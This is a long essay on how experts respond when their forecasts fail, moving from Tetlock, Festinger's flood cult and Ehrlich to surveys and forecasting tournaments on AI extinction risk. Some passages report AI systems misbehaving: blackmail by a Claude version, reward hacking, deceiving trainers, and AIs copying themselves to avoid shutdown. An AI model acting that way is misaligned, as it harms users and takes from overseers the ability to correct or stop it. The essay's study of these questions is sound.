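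Experts also said they had been wrong only about timing. This defence can be reasonable, because someone who warned in 2005 that American house prices would soon collapse was early but understood the market better than people who saw no danger. It gets weaker each time the predicted date is pushed back.

Forecasters also commonly blame a failed prediction on an outside event. An economist who forecast steady growth for 2020 may have understood the economy and been wrong because of the pandemic. However, something unexpected happens in most decades, and a forecaster who was 95% sure left little room for it. A forecaster who uses this explanation should also be willing to give up credit when an unforeseen event makes a forecast come true.

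Finally, an expert may say that a failed forecast was the right mistake to make. Some of those who overestimated the Soviet Union argued that underestimating it would have been far more dangerous. It can be sensible to prepare for a catastrophe that probably won't come, just as a smoke alarm is worth having even if burnt toast sets it off. But this justifies the precautions, not the forecast. An expert who said 80% and now thinks 10% was nearer the truth may have been wise to take precautions, but her estimate was still badly wrong.

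Any of these replies can be true, so using one doesn't show bias. Tetlock was suspicious because experts whose forecasts had failed, particularly those who had been confident, favored them much more than experts whose forecasts had come true. People whose predictions succeed seldom mention that they, too, may have been lucky or nearly wrong.

Tetlock also found a way to measure how much experts should have changed their minds. He asked some of them in advance how likely an event would be if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her view. She says that the event has a 90% chance of happening if she is right and a 30% chance if her rival is. If it doesn't happen, Bayes' rule gives her view a new probability of

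(0.8 × 0.1)/(0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 36%.

An expert whose prediction has failed should, by her own earlier statements, now think her rival is more likely to be right. Experts in this position usually changed their views less than their earlier answers required, and those who used more defences of their failed predictions changed their views least. People who explained most events through one big idea were worse at revising their views than people who drew on many smaller ideas.

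The method would suit the AI dispute well if the two camps could name events that they expected with clearly different probabilities.

### Changes of mind that stay private

Some people change their minds after a failure but never say so in public. The Loss-of-Confidence Project, which Julia Rohrer and colleagues reported in 2021, invited psychologists to declare that they no longer trusted one of their own published findings because of a mistake they took responsibility for. The final paper included thirteen of these statements.

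The researchers then ran an anonymous survey of 315 scientists from several fields. 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but fewer than a fifth of the cases they described had become public. The 44% may be too high, since scientists who care about correcting errors were probably more willing to answer. Fear doesn't explain all of the silence, since some respondents thought too few people had noticed the finding for a correction to matter.

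Somebody known for a view about AI doesn't have that excuse. A person who has written a book about extinction, or about why nobody should worry about it, can't drop the subject as quietly as a psychologist can stop citing a minor experiment from 2009, because people will ask why. She might have more reason to speak up than the scientists in the survey, and also more to lose. A list of public reversals probably misses many private ones, so few public reversals in a camp are weak evidence that its members never reconsider.

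### The flood that did not come

People often describe the psychology of failed predictions through a single story. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University, lost his job for promoting her teachings. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

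No saucers came, and early on the morning of the 21st Martin received a new message saying that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The group, which had turned most reporters away, now telephoned the newspapers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) concluded that committed believers with friends around them had responded to the failure by believing as firmly as before and trying harder to convert others. A year later Festinger published his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions, and change something to reduce it.

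Festinger's notes from the study were sealed until recently. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used them to argue that the book's main claims are false and that its authors knew this. Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, is not the Princeton philosopher of the same name who wrote about sunk costs and polarisation.

The book's argument depends on the group having made little effort to recruit before the flood date, so that its later behaviour would be a change. Kelly found that the group had made plenty of effort. According to the book, none of the more than fifty people who received Laughead's first letter about the prophecy published it, but a magazine printed it in September 1954 and printed a second letter in October. The group was also planning a book of its own. Martin's messages had instructed her since April to spread the news, and the observers' own notes describe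 members working hard to persuade five visiting teenagers.

The psychologists also interpreted similar events differently. In early December a man came to sell Martin a cemetery plot, and she and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December she lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book treats the salesman's visit as part of a period of little recruiting and the lecture to the sergeant as an example of the group's new energy.

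The researchers also helped produce what they reported. Members treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed, and Riecken asked him for help with his doubts. Laughead's reply sounds like a textbook case of escalation: "I've given up just about everything" and "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

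Laughead may have meant every word, but he was answering a man he respected who had begged him for reassurance. The speech therefore can't show what he would have said or believed without the psychologists.

The group soon fell apart. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting and no leadership. In 1955 Martin told a flying saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She later attracted new students under the name Sister Thedra, and they published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. Laughead and his wife Lillian never formally recanted, but Kelly found no sign that they promoted the prophecy again.

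Kelly's evidence about recruitment and interference is strong, but his claim that Martin and Laughead simply gave up the prophecy is weaker. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps it was their spirits that had been lifted. Kelly rightly calls this backtracking, but it also preserves part of the prophecy by reinterpreting it. Threats of arrest and commitment to a mental hospital would have discouraged the group from recruiting, regardless of what its members believed.

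Martin and the Laugheads also kept believing in aliens who sent psychic messages, and went on to study those messages together in Latin America. Kelly points out that, under the 1956 book's own standard, failed Christian sects were not expected to give up Christianity, so these wider beliefs shouldn't count as persistence either. That is a fair criticism of the book, but the survival of these beliefs may be the most useful part of the story for people interested in AI. Martin gave up part of what Lakatos called the protective belt and kept the core, and someone whose date for superintelligence has passed can likewise abandon the date and keep all the beliefs behind it.

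Other groups fit the book's theory no better. Researchers who studied a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i sect after failed predictions of disaster did not find the surge in recruiting that the theory predicts, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their own predictions failed. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly reviews the published cases and concludes that a group most often ends after its prophecy fails. Surviving groups are easier to find and study, which is partly why earlier reviewers thought that most groups survived. Groups that took their prophecies from a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, did better than those that relied on one person's revelations.

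Dissonance theory does not depend on this one case. In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the psychologist Cindy Harmon-Jones and her co-author note that thousands of experiments have tested it since 1956, and that Festinger never said that belief always grows stronger after a failed prediction or stays stronger. They cite a 1975 study in which Christians read an article denying that Jesus was the son of God. Those who thought the article was genuine came to believe more strongly in his divinity. But belief in the article was not randomly assigned, so these readers may have differed from the others to begin with.

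The theory predicts that people who write an essay against their own opinion will change that opinion more if they feel free to refuse. A large replication across many laboratories in 2024 did not find this. People did move towards what they had written, but they moved about as much when they had little choice about writing it. Harmon-Jones and her co-author reply that even the people with little choice felt fairly free. They may be right, but then the experiment was a poor test of the theory and can't be counted as support for it.

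A comment under a LessWrong post, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, argues that if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues illustrate their theory better than Martin's followers did, because their own prediction failed and they then campaigned for it very successfully. But Kelly accuses them of deliberate misrepresentation, and people who knowingly mislead others may not believe the claims themselves.

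Martin's group became quieter within weeks of its failed prediction, although critics of the alarmed view sometimes cite it to suggest that failed predictions will only make believers louder. The comparison is also poor because Martin's followers had to take her word for what the aliens said. AI researchers publish their arguments and test results, so anyone can read them and find out which arguments, if any, are bad.

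### Fifty years of the population bomb

Paul Ehrlich's career is a better comparison, because he was a serious scientist with a public thesis, a large audience and evidence that others could check. Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies, published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. He opened it by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. The book sold about two million copies and made him a regular guest on American television. He also helped to found a campaign group, Zero Population Growth.

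His fear was understandable at the time, because the world's population was growing faster than ever before and India, after two severe droughts, depended on American grain. But plant breeders had already developed new kinds of wheat, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia killed very large numbers of people during the 1970s, but far fewer than hundreds of millions. The world's population has more than doubled since then, and a much smaller share of people die in famines than before 1968.

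Ehrlich first changed the date. A later edition of the book said the famines would come in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, challenged him to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals and bet that $1,000 worth of them would cost more in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. All five became cheaper, and in 1990 Simon received a cheque for $576.07.

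Ehrlich said that his bet with Simon on metal prices had concerned a matter of marginal importance, which sounds like an excuse because he had picked the metals himself. But the loss was weaker evidence than Simon's admirers supposed. Economists later calculated that Ehrlich would have won the same bet over most ten-year periods since 1900, and metal prices were only loosely connected to whether people would starve.

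In 2009 Paul and Anne Ehrlich looked back at *The Population Bomb*, which they had written together although only his name was on the cover. They said that its scenarios were never meant as predictions and that it had helped alert people to real dangers. They thought its most serious flaw was that it was much too optimistic about the future. In 2015 Paul Ehrlich told the documentary makers Retro Report that timing means something very different to an ecologist than to an average person. In 2018, fifty years after the book came out, he told *The Guardian* that the collapse of civilisation was a near certainty within decades.

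Most of the defences on Tetlock's list appear in this history, and some have merit. The new crops did change the outcome, and Norman Borlaug, who won a Nobel Prize for developing them, warned that they had only given humanity more time. Ehrlich could also point to climate change and the loss of species, for which the evidence is far stronger now than it was in 1968. A person who comes to fear collapse because of that evidence isn't clinging to a discredited belief.

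*The Population Bomb* is harder to defend as an error on the side of caution. Ehrlich supported a proposal to stop sending food to countries considered beyond help, and he thought India was probably one of them. If governments had followed that advice, his error could have killed many people. Someone who urges drastic action because of a forecast can't count only the benefits of the warning when the forecast fails, because warnings can also do harm.

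We can't infer from one famous case how common such persistence is, especially since Ehrlich is remembered partly because he never backed down. But his case does show how someone can hold on to a thesis through almost any outcome. He could have said in 1985 that his forecast had failed, that he had underestimated how quickly farmers would adopt new crops, and that he was now less sure of his judgement about when societies collapse. He could still have argued that humanity was damaging the planet. Instead he predicted a broader collapse at a later date, at least as confidently as he had predicted famines for the 1970s.

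## What surveys and forecasting panels show about AI experts

Researchers have surveyed many people who study AI, and in a few cases have asked the same people the same question again months later. They did this because a single career cannot show how often such people cling to a view of AI's dangers.

### Familiarity with safety research

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstated the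 risk of catastrophe. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

Anyone who thinks an off switch will always work has a reason to think catastrophe is unlikely, so these beliefs would go together even among people who had never heard of the two camps. Clusters like these therefore don't show that people picked a side and adopted its opinions.

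About 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. They may have meant that the risk is small but that researchers should still take it seriously.

Field also asked how well people knew some terms from AI safety. Of those asked, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. People who knew the term less well were more likely to say that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The contrast looked sharper for scalable oversight,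 the term for methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew that term well, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the research, in which case sceptics who studied the arguments would become more worried. But concern could also come first, if people who find the danger plausible go on to read about it and learn the vocabulary, while those who find it silly don't. Field measured knowledge and concern at the same time, so the correlation fits either explanation. People who know what a "trine" is are probably more likely to believe in astrology, mostly because believers are the ones who learn the word. People who can explain how a virus spreads through the air may worry more about epidemics because of what they have learned. A survey taken on one day would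 show a similar pattern in both cases.

The sample makes the problem worse. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh, so that part of the results probably includes only seven of them. They know the terms because they work in the field, which they presumably entered because they were worried about AI. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and those interested in the subject may have been more willing to reply.

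A researcher would have to follow people from before they first encountered the arguments, or randomly assign who sees them, to separate the two readings. Field tried random assignment on a small scale. Each participant read one of four passages and then rated the statements again. Three passages were warnings, by the AI textbook author Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no reliable difference between the passages.

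Field wonders whether respondents were being defensive. They may have been, but a passage that takes less than five minutes to read shouldn't do much to change an opinion formed over several years, and Russell's arguments were probably not new to everyone. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

### A tournament and an eight-week argument

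The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that works with Tetlock, gave people much more time. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts on AI or other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of unusually accurate predictions about the near future. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

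Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. "Few minds were changed", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

Alexander suggested that many participants had never encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb it while also considering a dozen other questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues cite this remark in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, where they describe a second project that dealt only with AI.

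This project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the institute published the results in March 2024. It brought together 22 people because they disagreed strongly. The institute found the 11 experts in the concerned group through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two experts. Both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and wrote forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

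Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The table gives each group's median answer to this and some related questions.

| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
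| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes life very bad within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The debate caused little of even the small narrowing in the first two rows. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

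The rest of the table shows that these sceptics were only mildly dismissive. They were as sure as the concerned group that very capable AI would arrive this century, and they thought it fairly likely to do terrible harm eventually. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond.

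### What each side said would change its mind

The participants also searched for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Most of these questions had to have an answer by 2030.

One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments had mostly not moved the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would worry them. The concerned group said they would relax somewhat if several more years of progress produced no such system. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

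Otherwise the two groups wanted to know different things. The questions that concerned participants found most informative were mainly about whether researchers were making progress on alignment, while the sceptics' were mainly about new lethal technologies and AI systems that tried to gain power and did harm. An answer that greatly changed one group's views would often have left the other's unchanged. Neither group expected to learn much from AI's economic effects over the next few years, or from many advances in AI's abilities. A long run of impressive capability advances could therefore leave both groups' views roughly unchanged, which would be consistent with what they had said would change their minds.

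Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of how useful a good crux was. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25%, and there is a 20% chance that some reassuring event will happen by 2030. If it does, her estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. Her average estimate after learning the answer is

(0.2 × 6.2%) + (0.8 × 29.7%) = 25%,

which is her estimate now. This holds for anyone who follows Bayes' rule, because a person who expected to be less worried next year should already be less worried today. She is prepared to drop three quarters of her estimate, but four times out of five an onlooker would see her become slightly more alarmed and might conclude that nothing could ever change her mind.

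### Whether people who don't converge are entrenched

The eight weeks do not prove that either group was entrenched, even though ignorance of the other side's case probably wasn't the obstacle. The participants were thoughtful, had plenty of time, and could summarise each other's arguments well.

But fair-minded people can also fail to converge if they start far enough apart. A sceptic at 0.1% thinks the odds of catastrophe are 1 to 999, and a concerned person at 25% thinks they are 1 to 3. If both learn of a finding that is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by ten. The sceptic moves to about 1% and the concerned person to about 77%. Although they gave the same evidence the same weight, the gap between them grew from 25 percentage points to 76. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the finding would have to be about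 333 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, and few arguments made on a video call provide evidence that strong.

The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so sudden extinction would be very surprising. The concerned participants started from the history of other species, in which the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. They also trusted long chains of theoretical reasoning more than the sceptics did. None of this comes from data about AI, and neither starting point is foolish. But a starting point can be biased, for example if someone compares AI to the arrival of humans because everyone she works with does.

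The evidence needed to settle the groups' argument in the spring of 2023 may also not exist yet. If they mainly disagree about what AI will do once it far surpasses humans, they may have to wait until such systems exist, or nearly exist, to find out who is right.

Bias would also produce little movement, and there are some hints of it. Both groups said it would be highly informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. That could be identity-protective cognition, with people waiting to change their minds until their friends have. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants trust those peers and would assume that something important had persuaded them. Social ties also differed between the groups in the earlier tournament, where 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures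 don't show what effect, if any, those ties had on their forecasts.

Since all three explanations predict the same result, the result is only weak evidence for any one of them over the others. Suppose entrenched groups would fail to converge 95% of the time, and fair-minded groups with these starting points 85% of the time. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the groups were entrenched should raise it to only 53% after seeing them fail to converge. Convergence would have been more informative, because it is hard to explain if both sides were defending an identity.

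People in the dispute often attribute their opponents' views to bias anyway, as the mutual accusations of profiteering show. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) can't show how often either camp does this, although it used language models to break down the arguments about AI in 463 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. Its method sorts each step of an argument into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and moral judgements, with no separate category for an opponent's motives. It also keeps only conclusions about AI's risks and effects, so it could leave out a speaker's remark that his critics are selling fear. Nor does the paper explain why speakers reason differently.

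### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, three years after the tournament, its organisers could check the predictions for 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

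| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but the questions were far from independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so a person who was wrong about that would be wrong on all of them. Multiplying the ratios between the columns, which assumes independence, would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. The true figure may be closer to the ratio for a single question, which is between two and four to one. This still favours the experts, but on a claim about capabilities.

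Experts expected faster progress in green technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts were less accurate. The median expert predicted that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Most of these experts were not the ones who made the AI forecasts, and the subject was different. But people who specialise in a technology may tend to expect more of it. If so, the AI experts were partly lucky that their field advanced quickly.

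Across all the questions, the difference in accuracy between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than members of the public. When the institute scored people individually, neither group did better than simply predicting that every trend would continue, or even that nothing would change.

The most important finding for the dispute about AI is that people who did well on the 38 questions gave about the same estimates of long-term risk as people who did badly. If one camp's view of catastrophe came from a better general understanding of where the world is going, its members might also be expected to score higher on near-term questions. They didn't, but only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and hardly any tested the claims on which the camps differ. A person can predict next year's test scores well without having any special insight into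 whether a superintelligence would want to kill people. Many more of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists by then. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Whether experts' views have moved since

The best evidence on whether experts change their views comes from a newer project that asks the same people for forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the project's first results. About half the variation in experts' forecasts came from uncertainty within each expert's own answers, and the other half came from disagreement between experts. The typical expert was therefore quite unsure of her own view, which is hard to tell from the public debate because confident people do most of the talking.

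These experts were also more cautious about capabilities than the heads of AI companies. The median expert thought there was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Williams's list of recent AI advances includes a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic produced with Claude in November 2026, about a year after the forecast.

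The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. It covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. They rated how much AI would matter to society by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

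| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |

Both groups moved in the same direction, but the superforecasters moved about twice as far, which halved the gap between them. By then the superforecasters also expected artificial general intelligence slightly sooner than the experts did, with a median date of 2047 rather than 2050. So the kind of people who made up most of the sceptical group in 2023 did not hold rigidly to a low opinion of AI.

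The panel's superforecasters changed their views more in nine months of watching AI than the sceptics did in eight weeks of arguing about it. This fits the idea that the earlier groups lacked evidence, though the comparison is loose because the panel's questions were about AI's importance rather than its danger. Superforecasters also earn that name partly by revising their forecasts readily, so columnists or campaigners may not behave like them.

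About 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. One point is a big step on this scale, the difference between electricity and agriculture, and many people who stayed within it may have responded sensibly. Nobody knows how much nine months of AI news should have changed their answers, so we can't tell from these figures how many people were too slow to change.

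The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that the panel answered in May and June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, slightly higher than the median expert's 62%.

The panel also estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progressed so fast that it matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. An expert who gave those two answers should consider the catastrophe five times as likely if progress turns out to be rapid as she would if it were slow. She would still think it unlikely, and her estimate would still be far below Kokotajlo's 80%.

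## The public record of people who warn of AI catastrophe

Unlike most members of those panels, Yudkowsky, Soares, Kokotajlo and others who publicly warn of catastrophe have built reputations on their views of AI risk. They have also left years of dated statements, so anyone can compare what they expected with what happened and with what they said afterwards.

### Whether anything could count against the theory

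*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the most direct attack on how Yudkowsky and Soares treat evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded the AI company Mechanize, whose work their critics say will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer too. The three argue that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about alignment for years without foreseeing language models or predicting that AI this good at language and reasoning would be easy to make friendly. The three also say that whenever new evidence seemed to go against Yudkowsky and Soares, the pair replied that their theory had been compatible with it all along.

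Barnett and colleagues leave open whether the pair keep reinterpreting old claims or made claims too vague to fail. They argue that the theory is unfalsifiable either way, meaning that no observation could show it to be wrong. The difference matters for the psychology because a person who reinterprets a failed claim is protecting a belief, which isn't necessary if the claim was always vague. A critic would have to quote an early prediction that today's chatbots clearly contradict to show reinterpretation, but the essay quotes only the 2025 book and the material published with it.

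Yudkowsky and Soares start their theory from an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected humans for having children, and nobody could have guessed that humans would love ice cream. They expect training to give AI equally unpredictable preferences. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can only change genes, which hold nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like upbringing, and that someone raised where everybody condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of their essay answered that developers adjust those connections through a simple scoring rule, which they choose largely by trial and error. The difference between genes and connections is real, but being able to adjust every connection doesn't help much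 if nobody knows which adjustments produce which motives.

In an online appendix to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases of current AI behaviour, including a version of Claude that resorted to blackmail, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that drove users to delusion and suicide. They say these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts. But they also call friendly behaviour weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human failings, and rare in chatbots. Another commenter on the forum thought this did not matter, since a human with superhuman powers would also be dangerous.

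It can be legitimate to treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence, though this looks like biased assimilation. Suppose a new model has an 80% chance of doing something hostile in tests if AIs have alien drives, and a 40% chance if AI is easy to make nice. Hostile behaviour then doubles the odds of alien drives, and good behaviour must cut them to a third, since its chances were 20% and 60%. Good behaviour can count for little only if hostility is rare under both theories. If the chances of hostility are 2% and 1%, hostile behaviour still doubles the odds, but good behaviour hardly changes them. Yudkowsky and Soares may have something like this in mind, but unless they state such figures before the tests, nobody can tell their reasoning from bias.

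Their defenders say the theory is about systems far more capable than today's, so it would lead us to expect friendly chatbots now. For most of history, people's desires led fairly reliably to children, so it wasn't obvious until they invented good contraception that they wanted something other than what evolution selected for. An AI's real preferences might likewise stay hidden until it has the power to act on them. The commenter who defended the evolution analogy adds that if a human can think up a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a superhuman AI presumably could too, even if current models can't. When researchers produce deception in a laboratory, critics call the set-up artificial, although the experiment was only meant to show that such behaviour is possible.

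This reply works, but if present AI is too weak to refute the theory, its good or bad behaviour can't do much to confirm the theory either. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory whose predictions about earlier systems give some reason to trust it, not for an actual hostile superintelligence as proof. An argument that might well be right is enough to justify worry, but not the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares.

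Yudkowsky, in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, had answered this kind of criticism in March 2024 with a parable. The spokesperson for a pyramid scheme tells people to ignore elaborate theories, because everyone who invested has so far received 144% of their money after two years. A character called the Epistemologist objects that the spokesperson is also assuming that the future will resemble the past. The parable shows that a run of good results can be worthless as evidence once conditions change. However, people know that pyramid schemes collapse because many have collapsed, and because investigators can read the accounts. Yudkowsky's answer refutes the claim that friendly chatbots prove superintelligence will be safe, but it does not supply the evidence Barnett and colleagues asked for to support his own theory.

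Yudkowsky has also argued that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, a beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster will lose, though nobody can say by which moves. The chess prediction is right, but we know that from thousands of earlier games, and we have no similar record of conflicts with a superintelligence.

Another defence is that whether a view can be falsified depends on which rival view it is tested against. For two decades, people who warned of AI catastrophe said that general AI might arrive within their lifetimes and would pursue goals as an agent, while many experts expected narrow tools or nothing at all. Those were risky predictions, and they have done well against the view that powerful AI was impossible. They don't help against Barnett and colleagues, who also expect AIs strong enough to resist human control in some circumstances. If two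 theories predict the same events until the last one, nobody can test them against each other before then, so the complaint of unfalsifiability applies to both.

The symmetry isn't complete, though, because Barnett and colleagues make a prediction that could soon turn out wrong. They expect developers to keep noticing problems and fixing them, as happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against this, although one incident can't outweigh a long trend. Yudkowsky and Soares could best answer with a comparable forecast of how AI will behave before it is able to defeat humanity.

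Some people credit Yudkowsky with having already made such forecasts, by predicting how language models now cheat and misbehave. A commenter on the forum disputed this by citing a paper from 1998, before MIRI existed. In that paper, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Researchers therefore knew by then that AI systems exploit badly chosen rewards. At most, Yudkowsky deserves credit for expecting the problem to last.

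Both sides would have to state numbers to make a bet, but nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. Two people on the same forum discussed a way round this, in which the sceptic would pay $1,000 immediately. If the world was still normal at the end of 2034, the alarmed person would pay back twice as much, increased in line with global share prices. They liked the idea but put off agreeing on the terms.

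### How the authors of "AI 2027" changed their dates

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) gave critics much more to check in *AI 2027*, which attached dates and figures to a detailed story. Their median forecasts were somewhat later than 2027, but critics still tend to read the story as a firm prediction. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book as asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. But when *AI 2027* came out, its co-author Eli Lifland thought there was only an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2031.

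AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the forecasts up to January 2026, and later posts continue the series. The forecasts don't all use the same milestone. The forecasters define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every mental task. An *automated coder* is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A *superhuman AI researcher* is defined the same way, but for a company's research staff. The dates below are medians, except in the last row.

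| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | Starting point |
| July 2025 | AGI | – | 2033 (later) | Corrected errors in their model; evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 (later) | – | A conversation with another forecaster, Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 (later) | 2035 (later) | Progress slower than in "AI 2027"; first results from a new model |
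| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 (later) | January 2035 (little change) | The new model, with personal adjustments |
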